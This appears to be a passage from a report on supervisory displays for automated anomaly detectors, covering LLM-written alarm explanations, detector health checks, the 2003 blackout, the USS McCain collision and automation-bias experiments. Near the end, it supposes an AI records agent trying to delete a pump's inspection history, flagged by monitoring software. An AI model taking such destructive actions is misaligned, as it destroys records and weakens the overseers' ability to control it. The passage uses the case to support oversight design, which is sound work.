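The division of labour matters because language models are unreliable at calculating precisely with long lists of numbers. When Kang and colleagues removed the numerical tools, SAGE's score for locating anomalies in one set of web-traffic data fell from about 80 to 35 out of 100. The agents see a compressed version of the signal, with sample values rounded to whole numbers. If the pump's flow were recorded as a fraction of its expected value, a fall from 1.00 to 0.88 would not show in those samples because both values round to 1, but the tools would still have the exact figures.

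Kang and colleagues instruct the last agent not to add new anomalies, new anomaly types or unsupported causes, so that the report does not go beyond the evidence. No separate program checks whether the agent complies, and they acknowledge that such prompts do not guarantee a correct interpretation. An earlier agent may add anomalies that the four specialists missed if it finds them in the data or a chart.

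The report's required fields create another problem, because a single signal does not reveal severity or impact. An agent that must fill in these fields without other information will have to guess, even if it never names a cause. SAGE's confidence score, from 0 to 100, rates only the strength of the evidence. Kang and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated probability, but a supervisor who reads "confidence 80" may not realise this.

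A clear report can also describe the wrong type of anomaly. Kang and colleagues inserted artificial anomalies into 156 samples and checked whether the specialist agents found them, and whether SAGE then named the right type.

| Form of anomaly | Found by the specialist | Right type, among those found |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated point | 90% | 88% |
| Lasting shift | 82% | 93% |
| Change in a cycle | 54% | 75% |
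| Distorted pattern | 97% | 31% |

The figures for the right type are approximate, because Kang and colleagues could not establish how these values had been averaged in their records. Even so, the last row shows that SAGE located nearly all the distorted patterns but usually mislabeled them, so a report could point to the right stretch of data and describe it incorrectly.

Kang and colleagues also asked ten technically experienced people to rate reports on 25 samples, without knowing which of four systems had written them. SAGE received the highest average rating, 4.18 out of 5, and scored best for clarity. The raters gave its reports 4.18 for usefulness, against 3.07 for those of an earlier language-model system. But they could see where the true anomalies were, which a supervisor can't during a live alarm. The study also didn't test whether the reports led to better decisions.

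It also did not measure faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons actually produced the result. A report may contain a sensible reason that played no part in the detection. Engineers could test for this by changing one piece of evidence at a time. If a report lists a sudden pressure drop as the decisive evidence, removing the drop should clear the alarm or at least lower the confidence. If the result stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Ordinary software can also compare every number, time and signal name in the text with the anomaly record, and block the report if any differ.

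Speed may limit where such reports are useful. With the language model used in the main tests, SAGE took about 80 seconds to process a window of 400 readings. That is acceptable for the pump, but too slow when a supervisor must respond to an alarm within seconds. Kang and colleagues suggest that a simpler detector could select suspicious windows for SAGE to examine, but they have not tested how many anomalies the simpler detector would miss.

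### The pump's explanation entry

The supervisor can already see that the flow is 12% below its expected value, so the explanation can remain available on request. The experiments suggest that showing it more prominently might make the supervisor more willing to accept the alarm but no better at spotting false alarms. The outlet pressure should therefore stay beside the alarm.

| Field | When shown | Entry for the pump |
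|---|---|---|
| Reason for the alarm | On request | Flow is 12% below the prediction for this pump speed; the threshold is about 10% |
| Condition for clearing | On request | Flow less than about 10% below the prediction; the pump may still be faulty |
| Cause | On request | The detector cannot determine this; see the list of candidates |

The software can fill in these entries with fixed sentences and numbers from the anomaly record, so this alarm does not need a language model. A language model might be more useful for a fault that affects dozens of signals, because a supervisor would otherwise have to piece together a long list of changes.

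## Showing whether the detector itself is working

The explanation, the evidence and the priority all depend on the detector having raised an alarm. For most of a shift the pump's detector is silent, and its silence has at least four possible explanations:

- the pump is healthy;
- the detector has stopped;
- the detector is running on old or incomplete data;
- the pump has a fault of a kind that the detector can't pick up.

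Because faults are rare, a supervisor won't learn from experience to tell a dead detector from a working one that is silent. In the earlier example, silence is correct in 99.99% of windows if the detector works and in 99.9% if it is dead. A supervisor could rely on a dead detector for days before it missed a fault.

False alarms can help show that a detector is still running. A detector that raises 16 alarms a day at random times has only about a 2% chance of staying quiet for six hours, so a silence that long suggests it has stopped. If engineers cut the rate to one alarm a week, six quiet hours would be normal. As false alarms become rarer, supervisors therefore have more need of a separate sign that the detector is running.

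### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread through parts of the United States and Canada. It left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how the utility FirstEnergy lost its alarms without knowing it. Its operators depended on software that sounded an alarm when a power line disconnected or a measurement went outside its limits. Shortly after 14:14, this software stalled while processing an alarm. The system was not set up to notify the operators of such a failure.

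| Time | Computers | Power lines and phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | |
| 14:27 | | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about it; FirstEnergy has seen nothing |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | |
| 15:05 | | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails |
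| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server; the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again; FirstEnergy's operator sees no problem, having had no alarms |
| 15:32 | | The Hanna–Juniper line fails |
| 15:41 | | The Star–South Canton line fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells support staff that nothing seems to be updating | |
| 16:06 | | The Sammis–Star line fails, and the blackout spreads out of control |

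The operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, and used it to dismiss correct reports from outside. Equipment in the control room also showed signs of trouble. Screens that normally refreshed in 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a straight line, and the Task Force found no indication that anyone noticed.

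The computer support staff received an automatic page when each server failed, but they did not tell the control room. When they restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they assumed that the alarms were back and did not check with the operators. Better communication would have solved only part of the problem. A second report on the failure, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, points out that FirstEnergy had no periodic check on the alarm software itself, so the support staff could not have known of the fault for at least the 40 minutes between 14:14 and 14:54.

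The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had touched overgrown trees, and the Task Force also blames poor planning and weak support from the regional coordinators. But the rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so operators who knew the alarms were down could have searched the screens by hand. The Task Force's modelling suggests that disconnecting up to 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 15:46, operators would have had to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts, and even that may have been too late.

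### Heartbeat and data checks

A heartbeat is a signal that the detector sends each time it finishes a window. A separate program, called a watchdog, raises an alarm if too much time passes without one. For a detector that processes one window a minute, a limit of three minutes would allow for an occasional delay. With such a watchdog, FirstEnergy's operators could have known by about 14:20 that their alarm software had stopped, some 45 minutes before the first line failed for good.

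The heartbeat must come from the last step of the processing. FirstEnergy's diagnostics checked only whether the processes were running, and the alarm process was running but producing nothing. The watchdog should be on a different computer from the detector. The screen should show the time of the last heartbeat next to a moving clock, so that supervisors can tell if the screen has frozen and is still displaying the last good status. A heartbeat shows only that the detector has finished its calculation, and the data may still be bad or the model wrong.

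Two further figures describe the data's age and completeness. Age is the time since the sensor took the newest reading received. Completeness is the number of readings received divided by the number expected. If the pump's flow meter sends one reading a second and 54 arrive in a minute, completeness is 90%. The count of readings received must leave out values the software filled in, or every window will look complete.

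These figures reveal a broken network link or a stopped data server. They don't reveal an old value that arrives with a new time stamp, the digital version of FirstEnergy's straight pen lines. Checking for readings that never change catches this fault in flow readings, which always fluctuate a little, but not in the position of a valve that stays open all day. Only a comparison with other instruments will reveal a meter that drifts slowly.

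### Coverage and suppression

A coverage list shows which signals the detector uses and which faults it can find. Engineers can take the signals from the software's settings and the faults from the tests they ran before installing it. On the day of the blackout, the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability in FirstEnergy's region, was monitoring selected key points on the grid, but not the Harding–Chamberlin line. MISO's software received data showing that the line's circuit breakers had opened, but displayed this as a change in the breakers, not as the loss of a line. MISO discovered the loss that evening, after the blackout.

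Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing what the automation has access to and what it lacks, compared with what people can see. For the pump, the comparison might look like this:

| | Detector has it | Detector lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor has it** | Flow and pump speed | Outlet pressure, motor current, unusual noise, news of maintenance work |
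| **Supervisor lacks it** | Every reading from the months of training data | Wear inside the pump |

The upper right cell is the most useful when the detector is raising no alarms, because it lists what the supervisor could check that the detector can't. But coverage lists go out of date when the plant changes, and even a fault listed as covered may be too small or too slow for the detector to find.

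Suppressed alarms are easy to count if the alarm software lists them, but the count misses anything that people have switched off elsewhere. Shortly after noon on the day of the blackout, a MISO analyst turned off the trigger that ran the software for estimating the state of the grid every five minutes, while investigating an error in that software. He fixed the error but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. To catch such lapses, the software can compare its current settings, including triggers, thresholds and alarm routing, with an approved copy and display any differences.

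### Test anomalies

The most direct check is to give the detector a fault and see whether an alarm reaches the screen. For the pump, the software could take live readings, reduce the flow by 15% and pass the result to the detector. This tests the model, the threshold and the route to the supervisor together. Such a test would have shown at 15:08 that FirstEnergy's alarms were frozen. The Task Force lists the lack of procedures for testing monitoring tools after repairs as one of the causes of the blackout.

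Testing a detector on known faults can expose one that runs perfectly but never raises an alarm. A heartbeat signal would miss this failure because it shows only that the detector is running. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, trained six kinds of classifier to recognise fouling in a nuclear plant's cooling-water system. When the training data contained equal amounts of healthy and fouled operation, the median decision tree found 98% of the fouling. With five times as much healthy data as fouled, it found none, because the trees tended to label everything healthy. The neural networks' detection rate fell only from 97% to 82%.

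Engineers should repeat the tests after each update. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, changing the data, model or training process of a machine-learning system can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change.

Passing a test is limited evidence that the detector works. Even if it catches 20 test anomalies out of 20, its true miss rate for anomalies of that kind could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The result is little evidence that the detector would catch faults that look different. It also doesn't show whether the sensor works, because the software adds the test anomaly after the sensor has taken its reading. With one test a day, the detector could stop working for almost 24 hours before a test revealed it, so tests can't replace the heartbeat.

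Testing a live system is risky because a supervisor may mistake a test alarm for a real one, or dismiss a real alarm as a test, and an automatic system may respond to the test alarm. Testing a copy of the detector avoids most of these problems, but the live detector could fail while the copy passes. A compromise is to test the copy often and the live system at an announced time, with its automatic responses disconnected and every test alarm clearly labeled.

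### Drift away from the training data

A detector is trained on data from a plant's normal operation, but the plant's conditions may later differ from those in the data. Adelard gives examples of causes ranging from major changes in how a plant runs to the gradual degradation of a sensor.

Software can measure the distance between today's conditions and the closest ones in the training data. It first converts every input to standard deviations, so that inputs with large numbers do not dominate. The Chebyshev distance is then the largest gap in any single input:

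distance = largest value of |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*| over all inputs *i*

Here *x* is the current state and *y* is the nearest training example. If the pump's training data include speeds up to 1,500 revolutions per minute, with a standard deviation of 100, the distance at 1,700 is 2. Walker and colleagues favour this measure because it is easy to understand, and because a single input outside its training range is enough to cause problems. The screen can also name the input responsible.

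For the pump, the measure should cover the speed and other operating conditions but leave out the flow. A blocked intake moves the flow away from the training data as well, so including flow would make every real fault look like a reason to doubt the detector.

Walker and colleagues tested how models behave far from their training data, using three and a half years of records from a large pump at a nuclear plant. The models predicted the temperature of the pump's motor from other measurements. Their training data included only periods when the water warmed by 15°F or less between intake and outlet, and all 972 test points came from periods when it warmed by more. Each model also gave a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true temperature 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did for three of the models.

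| Distance from the training data (standard deviations) | Random forest | Support vector model, radial | Support vector model, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 43% | 18% | 53% |
| 5 to 10 | 11% | 14% | 99% |
| 10 to 15 | 25% | 8% | 100% |
| Over 15 | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The first two models were badly overconfident, especially at the greatest distances. The polynomial model did well only because its intervals became too wide to be useful. The radial model was the most misleading because it predicted nearly the same temperature, with a narrow interval, for all the most distant points. A supervisor who saw only the model's confidence would have had no warning that it was failing.

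A novelty detector, which classifies each new data point as consistent or inconsistent with the training data, did much better. It flagged 94% of the test points, and those it missed were close to the training data. But every test point was an outlier by design, so the test did not measure how often the detector would flag ordinary data.

Distance from the training data also doesn't reveal changes in how often each condition occurs. Suppose the pump's detector raises false alarms in 3% of windows at full speed and 0.5% at lower speeds. If the pump ran at full speed for a fifth of the training period, the overall false-alarm rate was 1%. If it runs at full speed four fifths of the time in a hot summer, the rate rises to 2.5%, even though every window resembles some in the training data. The software should also compare the share of time spent in each condition with the share in the training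 data.

### The record of true, false and missed alarms

All the indicators so far are indirect. The detector's record shows how well it has done, provided that someone investigates the alarms and stores the results. For the pump, 10 of 120 investigated alarms were real faults. A sudden change in the share of false alarms may reveal a problem that the other checks missed, though at this rate it takes months to collect enough cases.

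Misses are hard to count because they leave no entry in the log. People learn of one only if the fault causes damage or an inspection finds it. Some faults clear by themselves, and others end up in the records under a different cause. If the records show no missed faults, the only reason may be that nobody has looked for them. It is also unclear whether an alarm ten minutes before a shutdown should count as a hit.

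Checking silent windows at random is an inefficient way to find missed faults when faults are rare. In the earlier example, one of about 9,891 silent windows contained a fault, so a team that examined 1,000 of them would have a 90% chance of missing it. Checking windows that score just below the threshold is more likely to find missed faults, but the worst misses may be faults that hardly raise the score.

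Inspections scheduled regardless of alarms offer a way round this. Suppose inspections of the pump found 10 faults over the same period, and the detector had raised an alarm for 9 of them. The estimated hit rate is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. The estimate assumes that inspectors and the detector tend to miss different faults. If both miss the brief ones, the true hit rate is lower.

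### Data anomalies and automation anomalies

Jalaeian and colleagues argue that no number of these checks would let a detector report all its own failures. In their view, automation cannot reliably detect a mismatch between itself and the world, so the display must let people recognise one that the automation has missed. The argument is plausible for an anomaly detector, which has only its data and its model. A disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

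Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish data anomalies from automation anomalies. A data anomaly is an unexpected pattern in the data, such as a new trend, an outlier or an error. An automation anomaly is a mismatch between the real environment and the automation's model or processing, perhaps caused by a software bug, an outdated algorithm or poor calibration.

A blocked intake at the pump produces a data anomaly. An automation anomaly could arise if technicians fit a new impeller, the rotating part that drives the water, which raises the flow by 8% at every speed, and nobody updates the detector. The gap between measured and predicted flow is below the alarm threshold of about 10%, so the detector raises no alarm. Months later, debris blocks the intake and cuts the flow by 12%. The measured flow is now only 5% below the outdated prediction (1.08 × 0.88 ≈ 0.95), so the detector misses a fault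 it was built to detect.

Throughout this time, the heartbeat is regular, the data are fresh and complete, and the pump's speed is within the training range, but two other checks could reveal the problem. The test anomaly would fail, because subtracting 15% from the raised flow leaves it only 8% below the prediction. The average gap between measured and predicted flow would also stay near 8% for weeks, when it should be close to zero. A drifting flow meter could produce the same gap, but someone who remembers the new impeller can immediately identify the cause.

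Some automation faults are easier to see than others. During the blackout, when MISO's staff turned the automatic trigger back on, the software that estimated the state of the grid could not reach a solution because it treated a southern Ohio line that had failed at 14:02 as in service. The staff could see that something was wrong, though they took until after 15:30 to confirm the cause. A second MISO tool, which predicted overloads, still treated the Harding–Chamberlin line as in service after 15:05, so its output looked normal and gave no warning that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would cause an overload.

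The first case shows that automation can sometimes detect a mismatch, which is consistent with the claim that it can't do so reliably. Novelty detection could also warn the supervisor about a pump running faster than it ever did in the training data, but a check on operating conditions would not detect the new impeller. Walker and colleagues present novelty as a guardrail, and their screen shows it next to the diagnosis and the model's confidence.

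Adelard is more sceptical of such monitors. Its report describes three kinds, which check a system's inputs, its internal state and its outputs. A monitor of the internal state is usually part of the AI or depends on its results, so it shares many of the AI's weaknesses. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they assume that training and operational data have the same distribution.

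Human supervision has limits too. Adelard distinguishes suspecting that something may be wrong from telling someone who can investigate. FirstEnergy's staff became suspicious at 14:51, when they discussed AEP's call and worried that they had seen no sign of the event. They did not pursue it, and an operator contacted the support staff only 51 minutes later. Adelard wants operators to raise such doubts even if many turn out to be unfounded. It also warns that some AI failures have no visible symptoms, because a wrong output can look plausible.

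Jalaeian and colleagues want the display to show the state of the world, the automation's interpretation of it, and how the two differ. A detector can't show a difference it hasn't detected. But the display can put independent information beside the detector's output, which they also recommend. They based their fourteen heuristics on 120 articles and revised them after feedback from a group of 8 practitioners and then a group of 13. They acknowledge that the heuristics still need empirical testing, so the case for this one depends on reasoning and on accidents such as the blackout.

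One inexpensive safeguard is a conventional alarm that does not use the detector's model. If the outlet pressure fell below a fixed limit, the alarm would sound even if the detector had stopped or its prediction was out of date. It would react later than a good detector and could not adjust to changing conditions, but it would be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the detector.

### The pump's health strip

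The supervisor most needs to know whether the detector is working when there is no alarm to open, so a narrow strip on the screen should always show the detector's status. When the detector is working normally, the strip can be a single line, such as "Detector working, last check 40 seconds ago". The strip should open to show the following items.

| Item | When shown | Entry for the pump | Warning if |
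|---|---|---|---|
| Last completed check | Always | 40 seconds ago | More than 3 minutes ago |
| Flow and speed data | If there is a warning | 100% complete; newest reading 1 second old | Below 95%, over 10 seconds old, or flow unchanged for a minute |
| Operating conditions | If there is a warning | Speed within the training range | Speed outside the range, or an unusual mix of speeds |
| Last test | If there is a warning | Today at 06:00: 15% loss of flow raised an alarm on this screen | Failed, or more than a day old |
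| Suppressed alarms and changed settings | If there are any | None | Any present |
| Average gap between measured and predicted flow | On request | Under 1% in the week before the current fall | Over 3% for a week |
| Coverage | On request | Compares flow with speed; does not monitor vibration, leaks or bearing temperature | |
| Record | On request | 120 alarms investigated, 10 real; 1 known missed fault | |

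The strip's overall status should match its worst item. An average would show a detector with a perfect heartbeat but no valid flow data as half working, when it is not working at all. If the strip stops receiving information, it should read "unknown" instead of keeping its last entry. It should also distinguish "not working" from "working outside its training range", because an alarm may still be informative in the second case.

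Too many warnings would recreate the problem of false alarms. If each detector had six health checks, and each check gave one false warning every hundred days, a plant with 50 detectors would get about three false warnings a day. So only a late heartbeat or lost data should sound an alarm, which should go to both the supervisor and the support staff. The other warnings can appear silently on the strip. These limits are starting points, and operators have not yet tried the design.

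## Showing when and how to step in

The health strip shows that the detector is working, and the low outlet pressure suggests that the pump's alarm is real. The supervisor must now decide whether to intervene, how, and how soon. For that, the display needs to show:

- what the automation is doing now;
- whether the problem lies within what the automation can handle;
- who or what controls each piece of equipment;
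- how much time is left;
- what will happen if nobody acts;
- which actions are available;
- how to undo each action if it turns out to be wrong.

### Working out the time margin

The pump's record gives a time margin of about 60 minutes. For a steady decline, the software can calculate it as follows:

time margin = (loss at shutdown − present loss) / rate of loss

The pump is losing 8 percentage points of flow an hour, so its margin is (20 − 12)/8 = 1 hour.

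A clock time is more useful than a duration, because "60 minutes" goes out of date as time passes. Suppose the alarm sounded at 14:10, when the loss passed the threshold of about 10%, and the supervisor opens the record at 14:25. The plant will shut down at about 15:25. The standby pump needs 5 minutes to restore the flow, so the supervisor must start it by 15:20.

The supervisor can compare this deadline with the time each step takes:

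| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the outlet pressure and motor current | 2 minutes |
| Send a technician to look at the intake | 20 minutes |
| Decide and start the standby pump | 3 minutes |
| Wait for the flow to recover | 5 minutes |

All four steps take 30 minutes, so there is time to send the technician. If the flow were falling three times as fast, only 25 minutes would have remained when the alarm sounded. After the same 15-minute delay, 10 minutes would be left, just enough for the other three steps.

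The calculation assumes that the flow will keep falling at the same rate, but a blockage may grow faster as debris collects. If the pump had lost 6% in the first hour and another 6% in the last half hour, the latest rate would give a margin of 40 minutes instead of 60. However, rates measured over very short periods are unreliable. The flow should fall by about 0.7% in five minutes, so if single readings vary by half a percentage point, two readings five minutes apart could easily show no fall or a fall twice as large. The software can calculate the margin over several periods and display the shortest credible one. If the flow has stopped falling, the screen should read "not falling now" because "unlimited time" would be falsely reassuring.

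Designers may also underestimate how long people take to respond. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on taking control of automated ships. Early results for inland vessels suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Surveys suggest that it can take minutes on merchant ships, including the walk to the controls. In another study, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected the outcome.

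### Catching up after an interruption

A supervisor who returns to the screen after another task has to work out what has changed. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested whether software can help. Each of 22 students monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power, in a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place. When an alarm sounded, the student chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach", using rules based on the number of abnormal changes and exceeded limits.

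In half the scenarios, an arrow appeared and stayed beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly within five seconds. In half the scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Each student did three scenarios under each of the four combinations.

| Measure | Arrows | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | No | 80% | 58% |
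| Correct responses | Yes | 70% | 78% |
| Time to a correct response | No | 14.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Time to a correct response | Yes | 14.8 s | 23.9 s |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | No | 50 | 79 |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | Yes | 53 | 67 |

The arrows restored the accuracy that students lost when interrupted, but saved only about 2.5 of the 12 seconds they lost. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed students what had changed but didn't remind them what they had been doing. The arrows didn't help students who had watched throughout, and their drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% was not statistically significant.

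The gain after an interruption was 0.6 of a scenario per student. A real supervisor might gain even less, because the arrows marked many of the changes that students had to count under the response rules. Still, the result supports showing a short list of changes to someone returning to the pump's screen, such as "since 13:30: flow down 7 points, pressure falling, no commands given".

Replaying the missed period may be a poor way to show supervisors what changed. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, summarise earlier experiments in which people monitored naval airspace and reported changes after an interruption. Participants did worse with an instant replay than with no tool. They did far better with a display of changes that software had picked out, although they underestimated how much it helped.

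Smallman and Cook also propose showing trends before any alarm sounds. Their "Trendicon" is a small symbol that shows whether a value is above or below normal, which way it is moving and whether it is getting worse. If such a symbol had drawn attention to the pump at a loss of 5%, the supervisor would have had nearly two hours before the shutdown. Smallman and Cook acknowledge that this depends on choosing the right values to track, and they do not report a test of the design.

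### What the automation can handle

Severity alone does not show whether a person needs to intervene. The automation may be able to handle a severe problem but not a milder one, which could then get worse until someone acts.

Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2012), in *Guided Attention For Autonomous System Supervision*, studied this with simulated unmanned aircraft on routes planned by software. Participants monitored several missions at once and decided when to intervene in events that varied both in severity and in whether the automation could handle them. The study compared four ways of marking the events:

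| Method | Position | Grouped by priority | Adjustable to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Callout beside the map | No | No |
| Integrated | On the map | No | No |
| Categorised | On the map | Yes | No |
| Tailorable | On the map | Yes | Yes |

Participants were fastest and most accurate with the two methods that grouped events by priority. The tailorable method was significantly faster than the categorised one, but participants needed time to configure it correctly, which reduced its advantage. A hurried supervisor is unlikely to have that time, so a fixed grouping with good default settings seems safer. Cook and colleagues take the results as support for showing the automation's limits, though some of the benefit may have come just from sorting the events.

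At the cooling-water plant, the automation can adjust the valve when demand changes and shut the plant down to protect the equipment, but it can't clear an intake or start the standby pump. The screen should therefore display "automation will not restore the flow; it will shut the plant down at 20%". The supervisor then knows that waiting would be expensive but would probably not destroy the machines.

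Engineers can state such limits confidently when the limits follow from how the plant is built. Limits that depend on the situation are harder to state, and their entries need the same caution as the detector's own health checks.

For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that current displays do not meet the needs of people who monitor and intervene. Some of the military experts had improvised by circling important values on their screens and writing down starting values to compare with later ones.

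### Who had control of the USS *John S McCain*

Before the destroyer *John S McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in 2017, its helmsman wrongly believed that the steering had failed. The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48, and caused more than $100 million of damage to the destroyer.

In a congested waterway, the crew decided to move thrust control from the helm to the lee helm, a neighbouring station on the bridge, but steering control moved too, which nobody had intended. According to Splash247's *Insufficient training cited over US destroyer collision with a tanker off Singapore*, the system was in a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against such a transfer.

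The crew's response made matters worse. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* lists three things that together brought the destroyer into the tanker's path. The helmsman could not hold the course, mismatched port and starboard throttles pushed the ship unevenly, and a third station, after steering, briefly but significantly turned the rudder to port.

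The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the touchscreen controls made the crew's errors more likely. According to findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

The Navy decided to return its destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that sailors overwhelmingly preferred them in surveys. An operator can see and feel the position of a mechanical control, so it is easier to notice when two throttles are set differently. But a physical wheel can also be disconnected, and unless something beside it shows that another station controls the steering,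 the helmsman could make the same mistake.

On the *McCain*, different stations could control the steering and each throttle, so a single label such as "manual" would not have been enough. The display needs to show at every station who controls each function. It should also distinguish "failed" from "controlled elsewhere", so that operators start an emergency procedure when a function has failed and talk to a colleague when another station has control. A transfer should take effect only when the receiving station accepts it, except in an emergency when that station does not respond.

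The pump's supervisor could face a small version of this problem. Many pumps have a switch that gives control either to the control room or to a panel beside the pump. If a technician has left the standby pump's switch on "local", the start button in the control room will do nothing, and the supervisor may conclude that the standby pump is broken. The screen should show the switch's position before the supervisor needs the pump.

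### Acting or only advising

A supervisor may also be unsure whether the automation is carrying out an action or suggesting one. Christensen and colleagues found this in a trial with a five-metre experimental vessel in a Norwegian harbour. Their system looks for hazards that have to be interpreted, such as a flag warning of divers. After an alert, an AI model that interprets images chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of candidates, and the vessel carries it out until a remote operator takes over. Draft international rules for autonomous ships would similarly require a predefined fallback, a notice to the operator and a way for the operator to override immediately.

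Five people took part, three of whom had never driven a boat. Colleagues triggered the alert by hand near a diver's flag, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre. Each participant then came to the control station, where one screen showed the camera view with the AI's explanation and another showed a map. All five took over safely and steered to a dock.

Even so, several participants did not fully understand whether the automation was acting or only suggesting. Participants who watched the camera tended to miss the predicted path and detection time shown on the map. They found the explanation too long to read during a takeover and asked for the vessel's path and the hazard to appear in the camera view.

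The trial had no comparison group, and participants knew beforehand that they would have to take control, so it did not test whether the display helps people decide to intervene. The confusion about control is still a useful warning, because it arose with only one vessel and one hazard.

The joystick on this vessel also makes control a matter of degree. The software combines the two sets of commands:

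command to the thrusters = (1 − *α*) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × operator's command

At *α* = 0, the automation has full weight and the operator's input counts for half. When the operator moves the joystick far enough, *α* rises gradually to 1 and the automation's weight falls to zero. If the operator then leaves the joystick alone for a set time, *α* falls again and the automation resumes. The transitions are smooth, but a person who lets go of the joystick to read the map may hand back control unintentionally. Christensen and colleagues recommend always showing the current mode and announcing every transition.

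The distinction would matter equally to someone reviewing an AI agent's actions. Suppose an agent that maintains the plant's records tries to delete the pump's inspection history, and monitoring software flags the attempt. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent has deleted the files, is waiting for approval or has moved on to something else. They also need to know what the agent can still access and whether a backup exists. They couldn't learn any of this from an explanation of why the action looked suspicious.

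Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar would let agents carry out interventions too, arguing that agents can decide more consistently than people and are less limited by specialisation and bias. They base this on a review of published work, not on a trial in a plant. If a plant followed their advice, the supervisor would have to judge interventions already in progress, and would need even more to see what the agent had done and how to reverse it.

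### Whether to recommend an action

A recommendation saves the supervisor from remembering or working out what to do, which is valuable when time is short. It may also lead the supervisor to carry out a wrong action without thinking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured both effects in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it, order the right repair and control the system by hand during the minute the repair took. One group had no aid. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnosis but took over different amounts of the remaining work.

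| Aid | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out once the student confirmed | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

When the aid was right, students using any of the aids identified nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference to either time, and only the aid that also carried out the actions did clearly better.

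The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly before giving their first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aided groups. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable an aid has to be. When it is right, it raises the share of correct diagnoses by about 9 percentage points (from 91% to 100%). When it is wrong, it lowers the share by about 36 points (from 93% to 57%, if everyone who rejected the advice found the true fault). If *r* is the share of diagnoses that are right, the aid helps when

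9*r* > 36(1 − *r*)

which is true when *r* exceeds 80%. The real figure may be lower, because people who had seen the aid fail often would probably check it more carefully. It could be much higher where a wrong action is dangerous.

Being able to check the data did not prevent the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error. In a second experiment, with 88 students, 5 of the 11 who followed wrong advice had opened all the necessary readings, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower.

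This is a problem for the pump's main check, because a supervisor may look at the outlet pressure without taking it in. Putting the conclusion in words helps. If the pressure were normal, the screen should show "pressure normal: does not fit a blocked intake" rather than leave the supervisor to notice the conflict.

Experiencing a failure helped more. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail once followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. After an early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even after that. Supervisors could therefore practise on a simulator that sometimes gives bad advice. The experiment lasted only hours, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

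Carrying out the actions automatically had another drawback. When Manzey and colleagues took the aids away, the students whose aid had done everything were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than they had been before using it. The other two groups had improved with practice. All groups could still diagnose faults.

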